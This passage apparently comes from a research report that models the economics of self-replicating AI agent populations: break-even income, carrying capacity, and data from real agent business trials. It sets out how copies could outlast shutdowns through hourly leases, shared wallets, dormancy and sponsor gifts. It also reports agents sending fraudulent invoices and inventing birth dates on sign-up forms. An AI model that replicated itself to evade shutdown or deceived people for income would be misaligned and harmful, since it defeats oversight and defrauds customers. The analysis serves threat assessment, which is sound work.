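This can hold only if f is greater than c, so a population that meets it also meets the first condition. Crawley and Tanaka's growth condition for hacking agents is similar. The chance that an attempt succeeds, times the number of agents each success adds, must exceed the fraction lost. In their model, hacking skill determines how many agents are added, while here that number depends on money, which runs short as the copies multiply.

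The first condition is almost sufficient when copies are rarely lost. Biologists can create this situation with a retentostat, a chemostat that lets liquid out but holds the cells back. Rebnegger and colleagues ran one for 28 days with a limited supply of glucose. By the end, their yeast would have taken 62 days to double, and over 90% of the cells were still alive. With almost no losses to replace, the cells could survive on little more than their upkeep. The measurements imply that maintenance used about 9% of the glucose at the start and about 80% at the end.

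Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulated servers resemble the yeast because no one shuts them down, and they expire only when they run out of money. Their minimum income for survival is therefore the rent, €3.27 per server per day. If outside events also stopped 1% of the servers each day, the minimum would be €4.25.

### What moves the break-even income

The full formula, with a set-up cost s and an owner who takes a share p of all income, is

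f* = [c + m(cT + s)]/(1 − p)

The table changes one condition at a time. The last column gives the loss rate at which the population washes out in a market with $20,000 of open work.

| Change | Copying cost, b | f* per day | W* | Washout at a loss rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $13.00 | $963 | 0.088 per day |
| Compute price doubles | $600 | $26.00 | $3,714 | 0.027 |
| Compute price halves | $150 | $6.50 | $388 | 0.21 |
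| Loss rate doubles to 0.02 | $300 | $16.00 | $1,333 | 0.088 |
| Leases last 90 days | $900 | $19.00 | $1,810 | 0.029 |
| Leases last one hour | $0.42 | $10.00 | $667 | 63 |
| Set-up costs $500 per copy | $800 | $18.00 | $1,636 | 0.033 |
| Owner takes 20% of income | $300 | $16.25 | $1,368 | 0.064 |
| Owner takes 20% of surplus | $300 | $13.75 | $1,048 | 0.070 |

The price of compute has the largest effect on f* because it affects both the cost of running a copy and the cost of starting one. Without a set-up cost, f* is c(1 + mT), so a 10% rise in the price of compute raises f* by 10%. A 10% rise in the loss rate raises it by only about 2%. The lineage in the example could survive compute prices up to about $28 a day.

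The open work a copy needs, W*, rises faster than f* because income levels off as work becomes plentiful. When the compute price doubles, f* doubles but W* almost quadruples.

An owner's share has a smaller effect if it comes from the surplus left after running costs than if it comes from total income. Qu and colleagues' tax works roughly this way, since it applies only to money above a threshold. In the example, the lineage could give up about 64% of its income, or 89% of its surplus, before it died out. Leaving part of the surplus idle raises f* just as a tax on the surplus does, so a copy that spends only half its surplus on new copies needs $16 a day.

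These conditions are independent in the model, but some of them probably change together. For instance, switching to a cheaper language model may lower both c and v, and whether that helps depends on how much income the copy loses.

### What a shutdown destroys

A shutdown costs the lineage whatever it had invested in that copy and can't recover. With hourly leases and no set-up cost, the loss is at most an hour's rent, about 42 cents. Even if hosts stopped each copy once a day on average, f* would rise only from $10 to $10.42.

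That figure assumes that a new copy starts earning at once. If it has to wait d days before its first income, the break-even income becomes

f* = exp(md) · (c + mb)

because only a fraction exp(−md) of copies last through the wait. For a copy that rents by the hour, needs two hours to start and lasts a day on average, f* is about $11.30, which is still low. The washout rate of 63 per day in the table is less realistic, since it would leave a copy with an average of 23 minutes to find and finish paid work.

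Having to set up accounts and build a reputation can make the wait for income much longer. Suppose a banned copy has to open a new seller account and collect reviews, and this takes 20 days during which it pays rent and earns nothing. With $300 leases and a loss rate of 0.01 per day, f* rises from $13 to about $15.90. At a loss rate of 0.05, it rises from $25 to about $68, well above the $40 that is the most a copy can earn. At that higher rate, copies last 20 days on average, so only 37% of them reach their first payment, and their income has to cover the costs of the rest.

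Closing accounts that took weeks to build would therefore limit such a population more than shutting down rented servers, provided the copies rent by the hour and can move quickly. If many copies share one seller account, shutting down a single server has even less effect, while closing the account stops all their income. The effect of either measure depends on set-up costs and waiting times, which vary with the kind of work.

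### Savings, sleep, shared wallets and gifts

In the equations, copies spend their income as it arrives. With savings, a population can grow for a while even if it earns nothing. In one of Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulations, the first server began with €10,000 and the fleet had no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. The money paid for 3,061 days of server time, and the copying rules determined only how the servers divided that time. So a rising number of copies is weak evidence that they cover their costs, especially soon after someone has funded them.

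Savings help a copy through a bad month, but a shutdown may destroy them. By default, a server in this fleet had to keep enough for 90 days of rent after it paid for a child. If each copy in the example held that much ($900, including its current lease) and lost it all when shut down, f* would be $19. A parent could prevent this loss by keeping the keys to its child's wallet. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet, parents don't keep the keys, so that an attacker who takes over a parent can't also rob its children. The servers protect savings only when a lease is about to run out, by sending the money to the richest server still running.

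If copies share a wallet, the lineage loses only the lease and the set-up when one is shut down. Separate wallets don't necessarily make survival harder, even when some copies earn far more than others. In a second simulation, random payments left some servers much richer than others. About 160 of the 270 servers lasted less than 80 days, but the rich ones kept replacing them. This result only weakly supports using average income in the model, because the simulation set payments at ten times the rent, and roughly half of them arrived.

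Gifts reduce the amount that copies have to earn. Conway Research's Automaton software has a command that lets a creator add money to an agent's account. If a sponsor gives the lineage $130 a day, this covers the $13 a day that each of ten copies needs to break even, so a small group can persist without any paid work. The gift per copy shrinks as the population grows, so a large population depends almost entirely on what it earns.

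A copy can also reduce its running cost when work is scarce. Automatons that run low on credit already slow down their scheduled checks. Stopping the server and storing the files would save more. With no income and no savings, the population in the example shrinks by about 4.3% a day and halves in 16 days, whereas stored copies could be kept at almost no cost until work returned.

Some microbes similarly cut their maintenance needs as their growth slows. In an earlier experiment that Rebnegger and colleagues describe, a non-producing strain of the same yeast went from 10 to 3.1 milligrams of glucose per gram of cells per hour. Baker's yeast, by contrast, has a constant maintenance need at all growth rates. According to *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield*, Pirt later separated dormant from active cells because his original equation didn't fit slow growth well.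 A model of copies that sleep would likewise need to divide N into working and stored copies.

Copies may also buy services from each other. Faul and colleagues study the microbial equivalent, in which one species feeds on what another releases, and cite work showing that models without this exchange underestimate total microbial mass. Suppose $1 of each copy's $10 running cost goes to other copies, and the work done for that money takes no time away from outside customers. The average copy then needs only $12 a day from outside customers to break even.

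## What autonomous agents earn and spend in practice

The worked example used invented figures for each copy: income of up to $40 a day and running costs of $10 a day. Since the middle of 2026, several groups have given agents real money and told them to make more of it. Their results allow rough estimates of both income and running costs.

### Fifteen businesses, twelve sales

Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its December 2026 trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the models chose what to sell. They could not approach strangers or sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot, and they had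 to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours.

After 77 hours all 15 businesses had lost money. In the table, spending is revenue plus loss.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

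None of this includes inference. Andon Labs neither charged the businesses for it nor published what it cost, so the true losses were larger.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did the least. It spent $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. At the rates they were losing money, $1,000 would last one of Astra's businesses about 36 days and one of Fable's about 16. A copy that loses money slowly can run for longer, but it still doesn't earn enough to pay for another copy.

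Fable's best lines were same-day funeral programmes ($338 from two sales) and energy-code reports for builders ($316 from four). Each of its businesses took in about $44 a day and spent about $107. Fable spent an average of $156 per sale and received $63.

All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. If Fable had reached 4% with the same spending, its revenue would have been about $1,640 against costs of $1,711, so it would have nearly broken even before paying for inference.

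### Seven agents and eleven visitors

Bottleneck Labs, another group that tests agents with real money, ran its first trial in July 2026. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the trial, in which one agent took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours with $350. The agent made some legitimate improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a place to advertise. Bot detectors kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and it could not log in properly to Apple's and Meta's advertising systems. It eventually paid a testing service $99.50 to have people try the app. It also changed the price six times and finally made the app free. The app went from 61 to 66 users and earned no new revenue.

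Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, although the agent's cash fell by only $99.50. The other $347.50 is presumably the cost of inference, since the agent sent 320.7 million tokens to the model that day.

The second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), appeared in September. Seven agents, running on different models, each received $300, a computer, a bank account and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." In 72 hours they together spent about $360 of their cash and about $2,800 on inference. They had no revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

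Bottleneck Labs counted only 11 genuine visitors across all seven of the agents' businesses. At a conversion rate of 4%, an ordinary shop would make no sale to 11 visitors about 64% of the time. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the agents could not attract visitors, but very weak evidence that nobody wanted their products.

Two of the agents also billed strangers for work they had not ordered. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350, and the other, running on Grok 4.5, sent invoices totaling $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices, so the zero income figure covers only honest income. Nobody knows how much the invoices would have brought in, and a population of copies without a supervisor might support itself partly with such payments until banks and payment companies closed its accounts.

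### Doing the job and finding the customer

The same kind of agent looks much better on tests that supply the work. The most useful of these is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), because its projects have prices. It uses 240 finished projects bought from freelancers, ranging from architectural plans to animated advertisements. The median project cost $200 and the mean was $632.60. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the work passes if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

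*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. That is between the 2.5% of October 2025 and the 41.3% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2.

The testers also cap an agent's spending on each project. The cap was $30 at first, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the Center for AI Safety later raised it to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Dividing the cap by the success rate gives the most that an accepted project could cost on average, including the money spent on failed projects. The last row assumes that Fable 5.2 had the same cap as Fable 5.

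| Agent | Success rate | Cap per project | Highest cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $150 | $363 |

A year ago, an agent that used its full budget would have lost money on the average project. Fable 5.2 would make money on the average project, but not on the median one. Using the average is reasonable only if agents succeed at expensive projects as often as at cheap ones. This seems roughly true, because the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall on projects that took the professional longer. With one average project a day, Fable 5.2 would earn about $261 and spend at most $150.

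That sum leaves out the almost six in ten clients who would reject the work. A freelancer with that record soon has no clients, and an agent can't easily avoid rejection by checking its work first. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed GPT-5.5's projects almost three times as often as human evaluators did.

The larger difficulty is that agents don't have to find clients for the work in the index, which also leaves out projects that need direct contact with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that because the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and self-contained, even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work from end to end.

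In the income formula, a better score on the Remote Labor Index means a higher v, a copy's maximum income. Results on MMM-Bench depend much more on h, which is high when work is hard to find. A model can improve v a lot while h hardly changes. The formula counts only the time spent searching for work, but Fable's businesses mostly spent money on the search, and the agent in July was mostly held back by blocked accounts.

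The same distinction explains the profits in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs one vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the location, and has to bargain with suppliers who may try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average final balance, $15,515 over five runs, which is a profit of about $41 a day. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

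This balance also excludes the cost of inference, but here the agent would probably still make a profit after paying for it. A typical run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra's output costs about $50 per million tokens, according to the price comparison in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). That works out to $8 to $14 a day, plus a charge for input. However, the simulator sends customers to the machine every day, in numbers that depend on the weather, the season and the price, and the agent never has to advertise.

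### Diaries and the missing count of Automatons

Some agents and their owners publish what they earn and spend. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, an agent called samiopenlife reported that it had a budget of $30 a day for inference and completed one paid job, a bot built for an early client in its second week. After that it earned nothing. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts, a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and it found no work on another marketplace.

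Other diaries are similar. Operation Talon, a project with five agents, took in $29 in nine days against about $200 in subscription fees. In *AI Startup Race Week 1*, seven agents with $100 each built 764 web pages and earned nothing. According to *Cycle #96*, an agent system shipped 25 products but failed to sell them because it was not a verified human.

These are anecdotes, and nobody has checked the figures. In its post, samiopenlife asks readers to buy its essays, which gives it a reason to sound poor. An agent with a profitable method would have an equally good reason to keep quiet about it. Still, in both the diaries and the controlled trials, the agents could make things to sell, and their main obstacle was reaching potential buyers.

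The Automaton software would provide a more direct test, since its agents stop when their money runs out. But nobody appears to have published a count of how many automatons have covered their costs. Ethereum transactions are public, so someone could attempt a count. They would have to separate customers' payments from money that creators add, because both raise an agent's balance but only the payments are income.

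### What inference costs

Inference was by far the largest cost in the September trial, and its price fell during 2026. In June, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*. That was about half the price of the earlier Mythos preview, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. In November, Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

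The price of repeated input fell much further. At each step, an agent sends the model its whole history, most of which is unchanged from the previous step. Providers cache this part and charge less for reading it again. Anthropic's price for cached input fell from $1 per million tokens in June to $0.20 in November. Over those five months, the total bill for a copy that takes 90% of its input from the cache fell by more than a third.

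Token prices only loosely predict the cost of a finished job. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at its "high" setting cost an average of $6.72 per task on a test of whether code changes are good enough for a real project. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but at its maximum setting it cost $12.82 per task for nearly the same score. Fable at its maximum setting cost $44.70 per task and scored worse than it did one setting lower. Fable's reported score was 49.1%, so even at $6.72 per task, each acceptable change would cost about $14.

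Sometimes the cheaper model does almost as well. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, describes a test of 200 office tasks on which Fable scored 73.3% and Carbon scored 71.9% at a sixth of Fable's cost. Google both built the test and makes Carbon, so the result calls for a little caution, but for a copy that has to cover its own costs, the sixfold difference in cost would matter far more than 1.4 percentage points.

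A copy's daily spending depends mostly on how much it runs its model. The seven agents in September averaged about $133 a day each, though they were idle most of the time. The agent in July worked almost without a pause and probably spent about $350 a day. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a set of hard tests. A copy that worked like this around the clock would spend about $850 a day, the highest of these figures.

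### The income a copy needs

The table shows our estimates of break-even income, which is the running cost plus the cost of replacing lost copies. Developers don't publish the sizes of their largest models, so we use price as a proxy for size. We price the average use in September, about 13 million input tokens and 0.34 million output tokens per agent per day, then add $4 a day for a small server and $3 a day for replacement. The replacement figure assumes that each new copy needs $300 and that 1% of copies are lost each day. The last row applies Carbon's sixfold saving to Fable's bill.

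| Model | Inference per day, no caching | Break-even income | Inference per day, 90% of input cached | Break-even income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $118 | $125 | $29 | $36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $59 | $66 | $16 | $23 |
| A model at a sixth of Fable's cost | $20 | $27 | $5 | $12 |

These estimates are probably low. The agents' actual bill was $133 a day, more than the table's most expensive case, even though several of them ran on cheaper models than Fable. The token count may therefore omit some of what they paid for.

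Fable's businesses in MMM-Bench each took in $44 a day, more than the $36 a day for inference shown in the table. They might have supported a population if they had not had to pay to attract customers. But after advertising and other costs, each business lost $63 a day before inference and about $99 a day with it. More sales per dollar of advertising would close this gap, but a cheaper model would not, because even free inference would leave the $63 loss.

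The diarist earned $0.63 a day, about a twentieth of the lowest figure in the table. A copy that received one average freelance project a day would have about $110 left after paying for inference, several times what it needs for a server and replacement.

A copy could also run a freely available model on a processor rented by the hour. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the processor costs $48 a day whether or not it is in use, so renting makes sense mainly when several copies share it. Cheap hardware is too slow for this. The television boxes in Anthropic's replication tests produced only about a tenth as many tokens a day as the average agent wrote in September.

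### What three days cannot show

A business that loses money in its first 77 hours may still do well later. It pays for its website and first advertisements immediately, while reviews, search rankings and returning customers take months to build up. MMM-Bench also ran in the first days of December, when people buy things they don't usually buy.

The sales counts are also small. Fable's energy-code business made four sales at about $79 each and spent about $450, so six sales would have covered its costs. If sales arrive at random, four in 77 hours is consistent with a long-run average of one to ten per 77 hours, so the business could be profitable before inference costs or far from covering its costs. It was also one of the better performers out of 15, and top performers' results tend to overstate how good they are.

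An agent's results can also worsen over time. Two weeks after Andon Labs gave an agent a café in Stockholm, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported that business was booming. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that the Gemini model running the café lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with GPT. Samiopenlife lost all five of its sales channels within 40 days, and a three-day trial would have missed most of those losses.

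Short trials are especially poor at measuring the loss rate. At 1% a day, the expected number of shutdowns across all 15 MMM-Bench businesses is only about 0.5. In the September trial, Bottleneck Labs stopped two agents in at most 21 agent-days, or about 10% a day. That rate would wash out the population in the earlier example, but researchers who watch an agent closely will stop it sooner than a hosting company would.

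If a longer trial did find a profitable agent, the profit might come from luck, or from a client who could not hire a second copy. Suppose 99 agents earn nothing and one earns $1,000 a day. The average is then $10 a day, which is below every break-even income in the table. The profitable agent could pay for three new copies a day, but if it was just lucky, its copies would earn an average of $10 a day each and die out. They would do better only if they inherited whatever made the original profitable. A copy can easily inherit a method or a prompt, but it inherits a seller's reputation only if it shares the account.

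The researchers in these trials also supplied bank accounts and payment services, which would be the hardest things for a new copy to get. In MMM-Bench, Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, and GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon invented birth dates twice. An honest agent may therefore need a person's help each time it copies itself, while a dishonest one risks losing the account later. In both cases, copying costs more than the $300 in the table.

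A better test would be to start twenty copies of an agent that had been profitable for some months, each with new accounts and its own money, and follow them all until they either paid for successors or ran out of money. The average income of all twenty, including those that failed, should then be compared with the break-even income.

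## How crowding of paid work sets a maximum number of copies

A single profitable agent does only a small share of the paid work in its market. As it makes more copies, their combined share grows until they do nearly all the work available. After that, each new copy gets most of its income from work the other copies would have done.

The equation for open work gives the number at which growth stops. Customers post A dollars of work a day, eW lapses, and the copies take N · f(W). When open work holds steady, these flows balance:

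A = eW + N · f(W)

If the population also holds steady, open work is at its break-even level W* and each copy earns the break-even income f*. Solving for N gives the carrying capacity:

N* = (A − eW*)/f*

The carrying capacity, N*, is the lineage's income divided by the cost of sustaining one copy. In the running example, customers post $10,000 of work a day, $481 of it lapses, and each copy needs $13 a day, so N* is 9,519/13, or about 732 copies.

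When customers spend a fixed amount each day, here $10,000, the number of copies depends mostly on that amount and on costs. Doubling the work customers post raises N* to 1,501. Halving the price of compute raises N* to 1,509, and doubling it lowers N* to 313. The copies' abilities matter much less. Doubling the most a copy can earn, from $40 to $80 a day, raises N* only to 754, because copies were already earning 95% of the money.

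The same division gives a rough maximum number of copies for a real market. Claude Fable 5.2 with cached input had an estimated break-even income of $36 a day. At that rate, a market worth $1 billion a year would support about 76,000 copies if they captured all of it.

Economists reach a similar formula for human businesses. Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, models people who build software with AI tools and compete for a fixed amount of users' attention. Builders enter until the expected profit is zero. Their number is then the money that all the attention could bring in, divided by the cost of building one product, minus a term for attention that goes elsewhere. If a copy's income is simply proportional to open work, f = aW, the formula for copies has the same shape:

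N* = A/f* − e/a

Catovic concludes that cheaper production brings in more builders without raising their average profit. Similarly, halving the price of compute roughly doubles the number of copies, and at the new carrying capacity each copy again earns only enough to keep running.

### What each copy earns as numbers rise

The table shows the example at different population sizes, once open work has had a few days to adjust.

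| Copies | Open work | Income per copy per day | Income of all copies per day | Growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $13,062 | $34.69 | $3,469 | 7.2% |
| 300 | $4,000 | $26.67 | $8,000 | 4.6% |
| 500 | $1,689 | $18.31 | $9,156 | 1.8% |
| 732 | $963 | $13.00 | $9,518 | 0 |
| 1,000 | $639 | $9.68 | $9,681 | −1.1% |
| 1,464 | $402 | $6.69 | $9,799 | −2.1% |

The first hundred copies hardly reduce each other's income. At 500 copies, their total income is close to its maximum. At the carrying capacity, one more copy earns $13 a day like the rest, but it adds only about $1 to the lineage's total daily income. The other $12 comes from work that existing copies would have done.

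Growth therefore slows long before it stops. Starting from 10 copies, the population takes about 80 days to reach 600 and another 35 to reach 700. Over the first month alone, growth looks close to exponential.

Crawley and Tanaka leave this slowdown out of their theory of hacking agents, but note that the number of new agents each agent adds should depend on N if resources become scarce. A copy that buys its compute adds (f − c)/b copies per day, where f comes from the table.

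The shape of this decline depends on how the resource renews itself. In the familiar logistic equation, growth per member falls in a straight line as numbers rise. MacArthur's original model produces that line because its resource is alive, such as plants that herbivores eat. Let r be the plants' maximum growth rate, K the amount of plants without herbivores, and a the rate at which each herbivore eats them. Then

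dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K) − aNR

Both renewal and consumption are proportional to R, so R cancels when the two balance, which leaves

R = K(1 − aN/r)

Each extra herbivore thus removes the same amount of standing food, and growth per herbivore falls in a straight line too.

With an outside supply, the inflow A doesn't depend on how much is left. If each consumer takes aR, the balance is A = eR + aNR, and

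R = A/(e + aN)

This curve is a hyperbola, the form that Faul and colleagues also derive for microbes with externally supplied nutrients. Income per copy follows the same kind of curve once copies take nearly all the work. Each copy then earns about A/N, so doubling the number of copies halves the income of each. When there are few copies, the curve is flatter, because a copy can't earn more than v however much work is available.

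The difference matters most when there are too many copies. Suppose a sponsor pays to start 1,464 copies, twice the carrying capacity, and then stops paying. The population at first shrinks by 2.1% a day, while a logistic population with the same carrying capacity and the same growth rate when small would shrink by 7.8%. Excess copies in a market with a steady inflow could therefore persist for months, keeping income low for all copies.

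A living resource can also disappear. In the straight-line formula, R reaches zero when aN equals r, and *Les Houches lectures on Theoretical Ecology* notes that beyond this point the only stable level is zero. Some markets may work this way. A newsletter, for example, gains readers partly through recommendations from existing readers and loses them to spam. If copies drove readers away faster than recommendations replaced them, the audience would disappear, and reducing the number of copies later would not bring it back.

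Most paid work is still closer to a chemostat's feed than to a living resource. Data from a population near its steady state would be a poor test of this assumption, because any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short range. Rowland-Chandler and colleagues similarly argue that in communities of many species, the two kinds of supply can become indistinguishable under certain conditions when resources adjust much faster than consumers.

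### When crowding lowers prices

So far we have assumed that customers spend a fixed amount each day and that crowding only makes work harder to find. In an open market, competing copies would also cut their prices, and customers would then buy more.

Economists measure this response with the *elasticity of demand*, E. When the price falls by 1%, purchases rise by about E%. If E stays constant, customers buy

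Q = k · p^(−E)

units of work a day at price p, where k is the size of the market. Suppose each copy produces q units a day and sells them all. It earns pq, so copies multiply until the price has fallen to f*/q. The number of copies is the total work divided by q:

N* = Q/q = k · q^(E−1) · f*^(−E)

When E is 1, total spending stays the same at any price and N* is k/f*, which is the earlier formula without lapsed work. A lower price reduces total spending when E is below 1, which economists call inelastic demand, and increases it when E is above 1.

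The next table starts from 732 copies and changes costs, productivity or both.

| Change | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even income halves | 1,035 | 1,464 | 2,928 |
| Each copy produces twice as much | 518 | 732 | 1,464 |
| Both | 732 | 1,464 | 5,856 |

Halving costs always increases the number of copies, by 41% at E = 0.5 and fourfold at E = 2. Making each copy more productive, however, reduces the number of copies when demand is inelastic. At E = 0.5, doubling each copy's output halves the price, but customers buy only 41% more work, which 518 copies can do. A better model could therefore have fewer copies, even though together they do more work.

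Greater efficiency can raise or lower the total use of an input. When it raises total use, economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal. In the formula for copies, the paradox occurs when E is above 1.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, reports inelastic demand overall but some evidence of the Jevons paradox among very cheap models. As their prices fell, people used them for far more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. But total tokens would rise at any E above zero, so only a rise in total spending would show that E was above 1. The study also measures demand for tokens rather than for finished work, and the two could respond differently to price.

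*Demand for LLMs* (2025) does not settle how customers respond to price. Measuring this would require a change in the price of a model that itself stays the same, and the paper notes that the response may differ over months and over years. For copies, E is probably high at first, because cheap agents can take jobs from human freelancers as well as attract new business. Once copies do most of a given kind of work, only new business is left, and E should fall.

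*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of language models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. If all of a copy's costs fell at the faster rate, its population would grow by about 37% a year with an exponent of E = 0.5 and by about 250% with E = 2. Flagship models showed no clear price trend because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

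The price formula assumes that every copy finds buyers for all its work, but real platforms favour sellers with good records. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulated a labour market and raised the number of jobs each agent could handle from one to eight. When the jobs were similar, the best-rated agents took a much larger share, and inequality rose sharply. Inequality rose much less when there were many kinds of job, because agents could specialise.

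Unequal income among copies doesn't by itself change the carrying capacity, as long as successful copies spend their whole surplus on new ones, because total income still has to equal total costs. The population would then consist of a few high earners and many new copies that use up their parents' money before they find work.

### When copies bid up the price of compute

Rising compute prices can also limit the population. A few hundred copies on a large public cloud won't affect what servers cost, but a very large population would raise prices through its own demand. In the example, f* is proportional to the price of compute. If every extra 100 copies raised that price by 5% of its original level, the population would stop at about 559 copies instead of 732, and each would need about $16.60 a day.

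On a small cloud, the number of servers may limit the population before income does. Suppose there are only 500 servers, each renting for $10 a day. At 500 copies, each copy earns $18.31 a day, which is $5.31 more than it needs to break even, so all of them try to rent servers for new copies. The owner can raise the rent to about $14 a day before any copy drops out. At that rent, a copy needs the full $18.31 to break even, so the copies' entire surplus goes to the owner.

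Other buyers can also raise the price of compute. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that a growing share of demand will come from uses that can't easily be cut back, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Any shortage would then raise prices more, and new applications might reverse the long decline in token prices. A hospital can pay 10% more for compute, but copies at their carrying capacity have no surplus income, so the same increase would reduce their number from 732 to about 660.

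Crawley and Tanaka also mention that larger populations may be easier to detect and so lose copies faster. If the loss rate in the example had doubled to 2% a day by the time there were 583 copies, growth would stop at that number.

### Hanson's argument about copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) described how copying affects wages, three decades before there were agents that could pay for servers. It considers "uploads", software models of individual human brains that work as well as the originals. In Hanson's example, someone offers an upload who works as a contract lawyer the money to make a copy of herself, which would have to find its own job. She agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life she considers worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and pay it back.

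Many uploads might refuse to copy themselves, but those who accept keep making copies until the wage for contract lawyers falls to about the lowest that any one of them will accept. This takes only a few willing uploads, as long as there are enough of them that they can't agree to keep wages high. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and a large share of those still working are copies of the upload that accepts the lowest wage.

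Hanson's minimum wage corresponds to f*. In a fuller account he later gave Gizmodo, the wage falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the job. The hardware cost corresponds to c, and the training cost per copy is almost zero once there are many copies. He leaves out mb, the cost of replacing copies that fail, presumably because he expected uploads to keep backups and have legal protection.

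According to Hanson, wages could stop falling either because no capable upload thinks more copies are worth making at that wage or because uploads can't live on less. He expects the second in the long run, since uploads willing to work for little would leave the most copies. At that point, cutting a worker's living standard further would reduce its output so much that it couldn't afford even the lower standard. An automaton that saves money by switching to a cheaper model could reach the same limit.

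For AI agents the argument needs fewer assumptions, because it depends only on whether the program spends its surplus on more copies, not on how a copy feels about its life. Loans would bring the population to its limit sooner but wouldn't raise the limit.

The argument holds only if nobody restricts copying. Hanson suggests that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make, to keep prices up. In the running example, such a family would profit most with about 285 copies, which together would have about $4,100 a day left after all costs, including replacements, whereas 732 copies would have nothing left. An owner who wants money rather than copies would also stop at about 285. This restraint pays only while no rival lineage takes the work that the family leaves undone.

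Later economists mostly accept the conclusion about copies but disagree about the wider economy. The economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson nearly agreed that intelligent machines will earn only their subsistence, while humans, greatly outnumbered, will go on living well above theirs. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds a first phase in which machines do only a few jobs and make human workers more valuable, so wages rise. Wages fall only after machines have taken over most jobs, and they can then fall as fast as computer prices.

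Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives the standard reasoning about the whole economy. AGI here means AI that can do every job a human can. Output depends on labour L, capital K and productivity P:

Y = P · L^α · K^β

with α between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds, αP · L^(α−1) · K^β. If copies double the labour supply and nothing else changes, the wage falls. When α is 0.6, for instance, it falls by 24%.

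Inverting this formula gives an elasticity of demand for labour of 1/(1 − α), which is always above 1 and is 2.5 when α is 0.6. So demand for labour in general can be elastic even if demand for translation or bug fixes is not. A population of copies able to do any job would have a much higher carrying capacity than one limited to one trade, though each copy would still earn only f*.

Barnett acknowledges that capital and technology would also grow, and thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years. In the long run, he expects technology to approach physical limits while land and energy stay scarce. Wages would then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than a human needs to buy food. He puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) draws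 the same comparison with pre-industrial farming, when the population grew until the land could support no more people.

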